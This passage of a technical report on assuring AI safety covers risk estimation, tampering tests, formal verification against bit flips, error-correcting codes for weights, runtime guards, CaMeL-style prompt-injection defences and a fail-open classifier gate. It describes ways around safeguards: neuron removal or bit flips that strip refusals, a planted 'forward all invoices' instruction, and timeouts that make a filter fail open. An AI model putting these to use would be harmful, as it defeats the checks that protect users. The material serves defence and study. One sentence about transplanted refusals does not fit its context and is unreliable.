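| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

These failures aren't very rare, and the last reference value is based on only about 25 harmful replies, so it could easily be off by 20%. The story-writing model was a harder test. For one story opening, about 12 in a million continuations were toxic. The average of 40 estimates was within 5% of this rate for the best versions of the method, but the individual estimates had a standard deviation larger than the true rate, so a developer who ran the method once could get a badly wrong estimate.

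All these methods estimate risk, and the estimates can be too high or too low. A developer can get a guaranteed lower bound from the same data by adding up the intact model's probabilities for each different harmful reply found, provided the judge is right that those replies are harmful. But the same advice can be worded in countless ways, so this bound will usually be far below the true risk.

### Changing the model to find hidden weaknesses

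Evaluators can also leave out the correction and ask how much they have to change a model before it complies with harmful requests. In these *tampering tests*, they train the model further or interfere with its activations, then measure how harmful its replies are. The attacks that remove safety neurons are tests of this kind. Such tests amount to fault injection in which the evaluator searches for a damaging fault instead of trying every fault in a list.

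Ordinary testing can't distinguish a model that is unable to write a dangerous recipe from one that is able to but refuses. A tampering test can help: if a slight change to the model is enough to make it comply, it already had the ability and the safeguard only suppressed it. If compliance takes a lot of further training, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. A useful report therefore states how large a change was needed.

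What a successful test proves depends on what attackers can do. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can make the change used in the test, so the result is a lower bound on the harm that attackers could get from the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, users can only send it text. The test doesn't show that any text would have the same effect, so it gives no lower bound on the risk from users.

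A test that finds no failure doesn't give an upper bound in either case. Circuit Breaker resisted one attack that removes neurons but failed against another. Jones and colleagues likewise note that searches for rare behaviour in general can find behaviour that would never come up in practice, and can miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early.

Tampering tests are still useful for models that attackers can reach only through text. A request affects the later layers of a network only through the activations it produces in the earlier ones. Activations are also easier to search than text because evaluators can adjust them gradually, while text changes one fragment at a time. Evaluators may therefore find a weakness in the activations before anyone finds the words that trigger it. An upper bound would require showing that no activation change within a stated range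 makes the model comply, and that range would have to include every change a request could cause. Trying more changes can't establish this because there are far too many possible combinations of values to test.

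## Proving a property for every fault or every input

It is impossible to test every value in a continuous range one by one, but a single calculation can cover the whole range. The simplest way is to replace a number with an *interval*, which is a lower and an upper limit, and calculate the limits this puts on the result.

### One neuron by hand

Take the neuron from the earlier matrix multiplication that has the weights 3 and −1 and gives a sum of 1 for the inputs 1 and 2. Now let the first input be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second anything from 1.9 to 2.1:

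first term: 3 × [0.9, 1.1] = [2.7, 3.3]

second term: −1 × [1.9, 2.1] = [−2.1, −1.9]

sum: [0.6, 1.4]

The lowest possible sum is 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6 and the highest is 3.3 − 1.9 = 1.4, so the sum stays within [0.6, 1.4] for all the infinitely many pairs of inputs in these ranges.

The same arithmetic works for faults. Suppose the inputs are exactly 1 and 2, but a fault could give the second weight any value from −1 to 1. The second term is then between −2 and 2, so the sum is between 1 and 5.

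To analyse a whole network, a program uses the limits from one layer as the inputs of the next. If the right answer's lowest possible score is above every other answer's highest possible score, nothing in the stated ranges can change the answer. If these score ranges overlap, the program has proved nothing either way, because the limits are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two neurons pass on the same number between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies as independent. This excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

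Better methods track how neurons depend on each other. DeepPoly, for example, expresses each neuron's limits in terms of earlier neurons, so that x − x cancels out. It still loses precision where the network replaces negative sums with zero. For a sum x between −1 and 3, the activation is 0 when x is negative and equal to x otherwise. DeepPoly's upper limit is the straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 3 at x = 3. At x = 0, this line allows an activation of 0.75, although the true activation is 0.

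A verification method is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Methods that only compute bounds are sound but not complete.

### Four possible flips in a four-bit weight

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reasoning in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* to check every single-parameter fault in a network. Their tool, BFAVerifier, works on *quantized* networks, which store each parameter as a small whole number and multiply it by a step size. The parameters are the weights and the constants that neurons add to their sums, called biases.

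Their example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its parameters have four bits, which count for −8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1111 stands for −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. With both inputs at 1, the hidden neurons compute:

first hidden neuron: −0.7 × 1 + (−0.3) × 1 = −1, which becomes 0

second hidden neuron: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1

The weight stored as 1111 connects the second hidden neuron to the second output. Its step size is 1/7, so the weight is about −0.14. The first hidden neuron contributes nothing, so the second output equals this weight. The first output is 0. The network's answer is the higher output, so a fault changes the answer if it makes the second output positive.

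| Stored bits | Whole number | Second output | Higher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 (undamaged) | −1 | −0.14 | First |
| 0111 | 7 | 1 | Second |
| 1011 | −5 | −0.71 | First |
| 1101 | −3 | −0.43 | First |
| 1110 | −2 | −0.29 | First |

BFAVerifier can check three of these four flips with one calculation. A single range from −5 to 7 would be too wide, because the second output could then be anywhere from −0.71 to 1, so the tool separates negative values from positive ones. The range from −5 to −1 puts the second output between −0.71 and −0.14, which is always below 0, so none of the three flips in that range changes the answer. (The range also includes −4, which no single flip produces, but this does no harm.) The remaining flip produces 7, which does change the answer.

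The inputs can vary at the same time, so that the calculation covers infinitely many inputs as well as the three faults. If each input is between 0.9 and 1.1, the first hidden neuron's activation is still 0 and the second's is between 0.9 and 1.1. For the range from −5 to −1, the second output is then between −0.79 and −0.13.

### From limits to an exact answer

BFAVerifier goes through the parameters one at a time and calculates limits in this way. If a range is too wide for a proof, the tool halves it and tries each half, down to single values if necessary. A parameter that still fails goes on a list of suspects. If the list is empty at the end, no fault in the fault model can change the answer.

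Some suspects may be harmless, since the limits are wider than the truth. To settle these cases, BFAVerifier writes the question as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns have to be whole numbers. Every possible flip in a suspect parameter gets a switch that is either 0 or 1. For the weight in the example, the stored number is:

−1 + 8a − 4b − 2c − d

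Setting a to 1 gives 7, setting b to 1 gives −5, and so on. One constraint requires exactly one switch in the whole network to be 1. Other constraints describe the network's arithmetic, keep the inputs within their ranges and require a wrong answer to score high enough to be chosen. A standard solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a real exploitable fault and an input on which it produces the wrong answer. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no such fault exists.

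The combination is sound because the limits put every dangerous parameter on the list, though they may also include harmless ones. It is complete because the solver, given enough time, gives an exact answer for every parameter on the list. Completeness depends on neurons that replace negative sums with zero. Some networks use smooth curves instead, which linear constraints can only approximate, so Zhang and colleagues used only the limits for those networks.

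### How many faults the proofs covered

Zhang and colleagues tested networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and networks from ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. The networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and parameters of 4 to 8 bits. For the 8-bit digit networks, calculating limits for each fault separately took about 488 hours on a graphics processor, while BFAVerifier's calculation took about 15 hours. They describe BFAVerifier's calculation as up to 30 times faster.

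In that comparison, however, they analysed only a random selection of up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. The largest digit network they checked completely had 500 hidden neurons and about 130,000 parameters, which at 8 bits each makes about a million possible single-bit flips.

The table shows complete results for six smaller 8-bit networks, each with 20 images and one flip at a time.

| Hidden layers | Images safe from every flip | Images with an exploitable flip |
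|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 10 neurons | 0 | 20 |
| 3 layers of 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 layers of 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 layers of 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 layers of 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 layers of 50 | 0 | 20 |

In the last network, the limits showed that 99.9% of the parameters were safe, yet every image had at least one flip that changed the answer. An engineer who tested only a sample of the parameters might easily have missed such a flip.

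Zhang and colleagues started from 55 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property that the undamaged network satisfied, and allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in one parameter. Of the resulting 165 tasks, BFAVerifier proved that the property still held in 14, found an exploitable fault in 133 and ran out of time in 18. The two digit-recognition networks with 100 neurons per layer did much better. Of their 720 tasks, BFAVerifier proved the property in 612, found an exploitable fault in 20 and ran out of time in 88.

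Each of these guarantees holds for one *input region*, which for the digits means one image and every image whose pixels differ from it by at most a set amount. A proof for one picture of a 7 does not cover another picture of a 7 outside that region. In the table, the set amount was zero, so an ordinary fault injection campaign would have given the same answers by running each damaged network on each image. Only a proof can cover a region with more than a few images.

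The fault model also allows damage to only one parameter. A network with 130,000 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them efficiently to future work.

### Every input in a region, with the weights intact

Most research on verifying neural networks keeps the weights fixed and checks whether any input in a region leads to a wrong answer. This addresses failures that happen without a fault. An early landmark was Reluplex, a tool that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 together with 45 ACAS Xu networks and 10 safety properties.

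In networks like these, each hidden neuron is either on and passes on its sum, or off and outputs zero. Once a tool fixes which neurons are on, the whole network becomes one linear formula, and finding a bad input is a routine calculation. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns. Current tools therefore calculate bounds first and split only the cases that remain unclear, a method called *branch and bound*. If a neuron's sum is between −1 and 3, they analyse [−1, 0] and [0, 3] separately. The activation is 0 in the first case and equals the sum in the second, so they no longer need the straight-line approximation.

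Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

The smallest networks had about 100 parameters. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million, and the changes to its images ranged from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because one group of networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary.

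*Transformers*, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team that contributed the competition's vision transformer benchmark deliberately kept its two networks shallow and narrow. They had two or three layers and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and they sorted about 60% of pictures correctly into ten classes.

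Even for ordinary image classifiers, a tool can prove robustness for fewer pictures than the network classifies correctly. One of the 2026 networks, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays right if every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, about 5% of the 60,000 verification tasks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

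### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for a new tool called Agate, whose developer attributes many of them to a late bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had 1. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This is only moderate evidence that Vibecheck is free of bugs, because the scoring rules count a false proof as an error only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

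Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them, which can change the order of two nearly equal scores. Ladner and colleagues made their checks repeatable by fixing the software version, but they accept that some borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine. A proof about a network therefore depends on how closely its idealised arithmetic matches the real computation, much as ARMORY's results depend on how closely the emulator matches the chip.

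One remedy is to prove that the verifier itself is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for certifying individual answers as robust issued wrong certificates in some circumstances, which an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved that it meets its specification, using Dafny, a programming language with tools for such proofs.

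### Small changes to many weights

While BFAVerifier allows a large change to one parameter, other work allows small changes to many parameters at once, which better describes weights that drift or lose precision. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) proves a lower bound on how far the weights must move before the network's answer to a fixed input can change. The bound depends on the *margin*, the winning score's lead over the others.

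Suppose the winning score leads by 2 points, and moving the weights by a distance d can reduce the lead by at most 10d. Then no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer:

smallest dangerous change ≥ 2 / 10 = 0.2

This certificate covers every combination of small changes, including the pairs and triples that take so much computation to test by fault injection. But it doesn't cover a fault that changes one weight by a large amount, such as a flip in a high exponent bit.

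Exact answers are much harder to get when many weights can vary. With fixed weights, the equations stay linear because each unknown input is multiplied only by known numbers. Letting the weights vary too introduces products of unknowns. For example, if an input of 1 passes through two neurons in a row with weights v and w, the output is v × w. Requiring the output to be 1 forces w to equal 1/v, and a larger network can combine many such conditions.

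*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that letting the weights vary makes verification as hard, in the worst case, as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. This holds even if each weight can change only slightly and every neuron just outputs the sum of its inputs. When the weights are fixed, the usual verification questions about such simple networks are easy. BFAVerifier avoids the problem because a bit flip can give a parameter only a few possible values, which the solver can represent with binary variables. Methods that compute bounds instead of exact answers can also handle ranges of weights, and Ladner and colleagues list this among the abilities of one competing tool, NNV. Wurm's result rules out a fast method that always gives an exact answer, unless a large class of problems that experts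 believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

### Proofs that start from an explanation

None of these tools uses knowledge of what the network's parts do. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network produces its answers, offers a different way to shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied tiny transformers meant to output the largest number in a list.

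Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Testing the model on every list would take 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. Suppose researchers find that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it. They can check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 pairs, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. From these few thousand checks and a calculation of how much the rest of the model could interfere, they can derive a minimum accuracy over all 17 million lists.

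The proof can be valid even if the explanation is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning an explanation into a program that calculates a worst-case limit on the model's performance. If the explanation misses something important, the interference term is large and the guaranteed accuracy is low, perhaps too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest using this limit to measure how good an explanation is.

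The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose it contributes 1,000 errors of up to 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to around 0.3 or less. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. In a model with many layers, these worst cases compound. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

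The models had one layer and no feed-forward components, which recovered the most refusals when transplanted between chat models. The task is also unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest.

### What researchers have proved about language

The competition problem closest to a chatbot's safeguard is safeNLP. It uses two small networks, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other medical questions. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30.

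For each sentence, the researchers who designed the problem produced rewordings, some by changing letters or words and some with a language model. They then found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the numbers for all of them. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. If it succeeds, the proof covers the listed rewordings and infinitely many other points. The proof doesn't show that a user's next rewording will fall inside the box, and it doesn't check Sentence-BERT's conversion of sentences into numbers. Both gaps would matter if networks like these were used to filter the inputs of larger systems, as the researchers suggest.

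Work on full-sized language models is at an earlier stage. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) establishes a formal correspondence between transformers and weighted automata, which are machines that read text one symbol at a time and combine numbers attached to the steps they take. Mathematicians already have methods for answering questions about these machines, such as whether two of them always behave the same. The correspondence could allow those methods to be applied to transformers, but it doesn't prove that any particular model refuses anything.

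*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guaranteed limit on the probability of a rare unsafe output. It criticises earlier methods of estimating such probabilities because they do not guarantee accuracy. A guaranteed limit would improve on estimates that can be too low, but it would still need an exact rule for which outputs count as unsafe.

### Can anyone specify harm?

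In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want proofs to play a much larger part. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as power grids or aircraft, and so should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They think research could plausibly deliver such guarantees without making the systems uncompetitive.

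Critics reply that nobody can write a formal specification of harm. A digit has a correct label and a collision-avoidance system has a correct direction to turn, but whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous depends on what the reader already knows, owns and intends, none of which is in the text. A specification of harm would therefore need a model of the reader, and if that model were wrong, a system proven to meet the specification could still help someone make a weapon.

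Supporters can answer that a specification can be useful without capturing all harm. It can be deliberately strict and cover measurable quantities. For a chemical plant's control system, "the pressure never exceeds this limit" is exact, and a violation matters whatever anyone intended. Supporters can also point out that testing relies on a definition of harm too, which may be hidden in the instructions to a judge, while a written specification at least lets other people see what it leaves out.

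That answer is good for the chemical plant but weaker for a chatbot. A chatbot can discuss any subject, so a strict specification would either forbid much useful text or omit most kinds of harm. Testers can also recognise a kind of harmful reply they hadn't thought of and add it to their definition, whereas a proof covers only what is already in its specification. For refusal in general, the critics currently have the better argument.

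The question about faults is easier because the undamaged model can serve as the specification. An engineer could try to prove that no single flip changes which fragment of text the model scores highest after a given prompt. If the model always picks the highest-scoring fragment, and the proof also holds for each later fragment of its refusal, then no single flip can remove the refusal. The proof doesn't require a definition of harm, but it wouldn't show that the undamaged model's reply was safe.

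Model size is the obstacle here. BFAVerifier needed about 12 minutes per image for networks with 110,000 to 130,000 parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters has over 60,000 times as many to check, and each check would take roughly 60,000 times as long. At that rate, verifying one fragment of one reply would take around 100,000 years on a single graphics processor, and the limits might be too loose to prove anything. For one fixed prompt, simulating every single-bit flip would be quicker, at about 2,000 machine-years. The proof would therefore be worthwhile only if it covered a whole region of prompts, and that region, like the boxes in safeNLP, might not contain the wording an attacker uses.

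## Placing part of the guarantee in conventional code

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will refuse every dangerous request, but an engineer can prove properties of a small program that checks for problems before they cause harm. The program might check the weights before the model uses them, or check an agent's payment before it reaches the bank. If it is only a few dozen lines long, the engineer can test it as thoroughly as the bootloader.

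Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach. They base the safety argument on simpler "guards" around the AI and on as few assumptions as possible about the AI itself. They welcome efforts to make the AI more reliable, but point out that these efforts don't justify claiming a limit on how often it will fail.

### Noticing a flipped bit

Testing whether any single bit flip could remove a model's refusals would take thousands of machine-years, because the engineer has to observe what each flip does. Detecting that a bit has flipped is much easier.

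The simplest method is a *parity bit*. The seven bits 1011010 contain four 1s. The software adds an eighth bit, here a 0, to keep the number of 1s even. If any one of the eight bits flips, the number of 1s becomes odd. This is true whatever the seven bits are, so the proof covers every weight in every model. The check misses two flips, because the number of 1s stays even.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a scheme for image networks that replaces each weight's lowest-order bit with a parity bit, so it needs no extra memory. If the parity is wrong, the software sets the weight to zero. This kept accuracy above 85% with up to 2 flips in every 100,000 bits.

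A Hamming code can restore the original value. It stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The check bits make the number of 1s even in each of these groups:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
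| After a flip in position 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the flip, groups 2 and 4 have an odd number of 1s and group 1 still has an even number. Adding the numbers of the odd groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the damaged bit. This method locates any single flip, because each of the seven positions belongs to a different combination of groups. But if positions 6 and 7 both flip, only group 1 is odd. The software then flips position 1, which was correct, and leaves the two damaged data bits wrong.

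Codes like these replace a claim about the model's behaviour with a claim about its storage:

behaviour: for every single flip, the model still refuses

storage: for every single flip, the checker raises an alarm or repairs the bit

An engineer can prove the storage claim without running the model or defining harm.

A checksum can cover a whole file of weights, and a good one will detect almost any number of bit flips. But a checksum computed only when the model loads misses later flips in memory. Karamat and colleagues add that comparing a large model with a clean copy and restoring it is often impractical, because moving so much data is slow. Their tool first compares the activations of the model and the clean copy to find the damaged part, then compares checksums only there.

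Another scheme they describe, LM-Fix, runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the result with a stored one. This is again a check on behaviour, and it can miss bit flips that hardly affect that input. For example, it might not detect a flip that matters only for requests about nerve agents.

### Repairing many flips at once

Bit flips can be far more common on chips that run at a low voltage to save power. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects weights with a stronger code called BCH. For language models, it groups the four highest bits of each of 12 weights, or 48 bits, and adds 88 check bits so that it can repair up to 12 errors in the group. An attack that flips only sign bits causes at most one error per weight, so the code repairs all the errors such an attack causes in the weights it covers, provided the check bits are intact.

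SANAI needs no extra memory, because it hides the check bits in the low-order bits of other layers, where small changes hardly affect the answers. This limits how much of a model it can protect. If the code covers three bits of each protected weight, each of these weights needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits, while each of the other weights has room for 5. If p is the protected share of the model:

5.5 × p ≤ 5 × (1 − p), so p ≤ 48%

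With four bits per weight, the limit is about 41%. Rahaman and colleagues therefore protect the most fragile layers. They find these layers in image networks by flipping bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy.

Their main tests assume that flips are random and independent, and that none hit the layers holding the check bits. The table shows some results with protection. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

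| Network and measure | No flips | 6% of bits flipped | A higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on small pictures | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% (at 12%) |
| ViT-B/16, accuracy on photographs | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% (at 12%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.74 (at 8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU score | 77.9% | 51.9% | – |

These results are impressive, since unprotected ResNet-18 does no better than chance once 8% of bits have flipped. But Rahaman and colleagues overstate them in saying that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal at flip rates up to 12%. ViT-B/16 lost almost eight points, and the results for language models stop at a flip rate of 8%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the fall in Qwen's MMLU score to check bits stored in the damaged layers. When flips could hit every layer of ResNet-18, its accuracy at a 12% flip rate was 89.3%.

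SANAI also repaired damage from deliberate attacks. Ten chosen bit flips lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 71% to 27%, close to guessing, and SANAI restored every damaged bit. On a small Qwen model, an attacker who knew the code and its layout needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did without protection. A secret key can hide the layout by scattering neighbouring weights across different groups. An attacker without the key did no lasting damage, even with 1,300 errors.

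None of these tests measured refusals. Rahaman and colleagues choose which layers to protect based on their effect on general performance, so a flip that removes refusals could be in the unprotected part of the model. In one image network, SANAI repaired every group of weights it covered, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the unprotected 90%.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a small circuit that checks the weights for damage as the chip loads them and leaves repair to software. For each block of sixteen 8-bit weights, it covers the top seven bits of every weight and stores 14 check bits in the lowest positions. They report that it detects every single-bit flip, adds no delay and makes their test chip only 0.41% larger. However, the 112 covered bits and 14 check bits account for only 126 of the block's 128 bits, so two lowest-order bits seem to be unprotected.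 A flip in either would change a weight by only one step, but a claim to detect every flip would have to exclude those two bits.

### What correct weights don't guarantee

Even a perfect check establishes only that the stored weights are the ones somebody approved. It doesn't detect a faulty register or arithmetic unit that corrupts the calculation after the chip has loaded the correct weights.

It doesn't cover authorised changes either. If a developer retrains a model, accidentally weakens its refusals and then computes a new checksum, the check will pass. SANAI's check bits can even survive retraining, as they did in two image networks through ten rounds of further training at ordinary settings. Rahaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for repairing flips, but it also means that intact check bits don't rule out retraining.

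Finally, a jailbreak works without changing any weights. To catch that failure, a guard has to examine what the model does.

### Range checks on activations

Geissler and colleagues added range checks to image networks. These checks can catch many faults that happen during a calculation. They set the limits by recording the smallest and largest activations on 143,000 training pictures for the main tests and 83,000 for a test with traffic-camera pictures. The program replaces any later activation that is outside its limits.

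They tried several replacements. *Ranger* uses the nearest limit, so with limits of 0 and 20, an activation of a billion becomes 20. *Clipper* uses zero, which is often the better guess because the most harmful flip turns the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1, and a number with a 0 in that position is small.

Ten flips in the sign and exponent bits of the weights made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half of the images they had previously classified correctly. Clipper reduced this to about 1% or less. When the flips were in activations instead, Clipper reduced the error rate from at least 32% to under 0.5%.

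Geissler and colleagues use these results in a structured safety argument. Its main claim is that the system is safe enough when memory faults occur, and three other claims support it:

- The system detects critical faults.
- It reduces their effects.
- It doesn't make the remaining errors more severe.

To measure severity, they used traffic-camera images and counted an error as critical if the network mistook something for a less vulnerable object, such as a pedestrian for a car or for empty background. The checks reduced critical errors at least roughly in proportion to all errors, so the remaining errors were no worse on average.

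The argument also explicitly assumes that the simulated faults resemble real ones, that the fault rate is known, and that a backup is available when the calculation breaks down completely. It further assumes that the computer stores numbers with eight exponent bits. The 8-bit integers in SANAI have no exponent, so a bit flip changes a weight by at most half its range and may leave every activation within normal limits. Good results for range checks in one number format are therefore weak evidence that they will work in another.

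### A simple controller that can take over

A guard that checks actions can stop a failure whatever caused it. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes control if the aircraft is about to leave that airspace. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*.

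The guidance system has to take over early enough. If the aircraft flies at up to 20 metres per second, the monitor checks its position once a second, and turning round takes up to 150 metres, then the monitor must act whenever the boundary is less than this far away:

20 × 1 + 150 = 170 metres

If these figures are right and the conventional systems work, the aircraft stays inside the boundary whatever the AI does, even if the AI has damaged weights, was poorly trained or receives an unexpected input. Engineers can use ordinary methods to analyse the remaining assumptions, such as the accuracy of the navigation system.

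A self-driving car is harder to guard. Checking that a planned manoeuvre is safe takes only some physics, but the guard also needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them usually requires a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "unassuredly guarded", because the guard depends on machine learning.

A simpler guard could use conventional software for emergency braking, but it would cover fewer hazards. In American tests, the automatic braking in ordinary cars gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Sometimes designers can change the task instead. For example, a shuttle bus with its own isolated track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

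A guard for a chatbot's replies has the same problem as the car's guard, because it also has to be a trained model. An AI agent's actions are easier to check, because a tool request contains an exact tool name and exact arguments.

### Keeping untrusted text away from permissions

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted, such as "forward all invoices to this address". This attack is called *prompt injection*. Training can make a model less likely to follow such instructions, but can't guarantee that it won't.

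CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what the planted text can affect. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting:

1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the chat, extract Bob's address, send the message.
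2. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs this plan and calls the tools.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools, extracts the address from the chat.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of code that allow or deny the call based on its arguments and their labels.

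An attacker who writes in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never receives the chat. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address, but that address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block anything from being sent to it.

The guarantee is useful because it assumes nothing about the quarantined model:

for every output of the quarantined model: no tool call goes ahead unless the policy allows it

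This covers every possible fault in that model's weights and every text an attacker might write, but it relies on the interpreter, the policies and the user's request. If a policy allows something harmful, CaMeL will allow it too.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. But when Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using a small Claude model, CaMeL completed only 49. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that a stronger model would probably reduce. Most of the remaining 26 failed because a policy blocked the plan. A rule against sending messages to addresses from a group chat also blocks the legitimate request about Bob.

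CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan beforehand. It translates the plan into a diagram of states and possible next steps, and a *model checker* then tests a rule on every path through the diagram. One rule for a security team is that the agent must ask for human approval before cutting a computer off from the network. Because the diagram allows a loop to run any number of times, CaMeLoT doesn't miss a violation in a loop, but it may reject some safe plans.

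CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo tasks. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in a test about the order of steps, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed this test around rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so it shows what CaMeLoT adds but isn't a fair comparison of the two systems.

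The interpreter also has to be correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the restricted Python used to write the plans is flexible enough to make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. Systems with several agents also need more work, because an injection can pass from one agent to the next. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), text planted in a database reaches one agent directly and then a second through the first one's output.

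### A gate that fails open

A guard can also fail because of how its own code handles errors. This program sends a chatbot's reply unless a classifier objects:

```
1  blocked = false
2  try:
3      verdict = classify(reply)    # wait at most 2 seconds
4      if verdict == "harmful":
5          blocked = true
6  if an error occurs:
7      write it to the log
8  if not blocked:
9      send(reply)
```

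With a harmful reply and a working classifier, line 5 blocks the reply. An engineer can then inject faults into the call on line 3, one at a time, much as SQLite's developers make one memory request fail after another:

| Injected fault | What the program does | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Jumps to line 7 and logs the error | Sent |
| Exception, such as the classifier running out of memory | Jumps to line 7 and logs the error | Sent |
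| Empty response | Finds on line 4 that the response isn't "harmful" | Sent |

All three faults make the gate *fail open*, so the classifier is a single point of failure. The empty response is the worst because nothing appears in the log. An attacker might be able to cause a timeout, for example by asking for a very long reply.

The remedy is to send the reply only if the classifier approves it:

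```
1  allowed = false
2  try:
3      verdict = classify(reply)    # wait at most 2 seconds
4      if verdict == "harmless":
5          allowed = true
6  if an error occurs:
7      write it to the log
8  if allowed:
9      send(reply)
10 else:
11     send("No reply is available.")
```

Now all three faults make the gate *fail closed*, and the user gets the message on line 11. The call on line 3 can end in only three ways: it returns exactly "harmless", returns something else, or returns nothing in time. The engineer can test all three, and the result holds regardless of how the classifier works internally.

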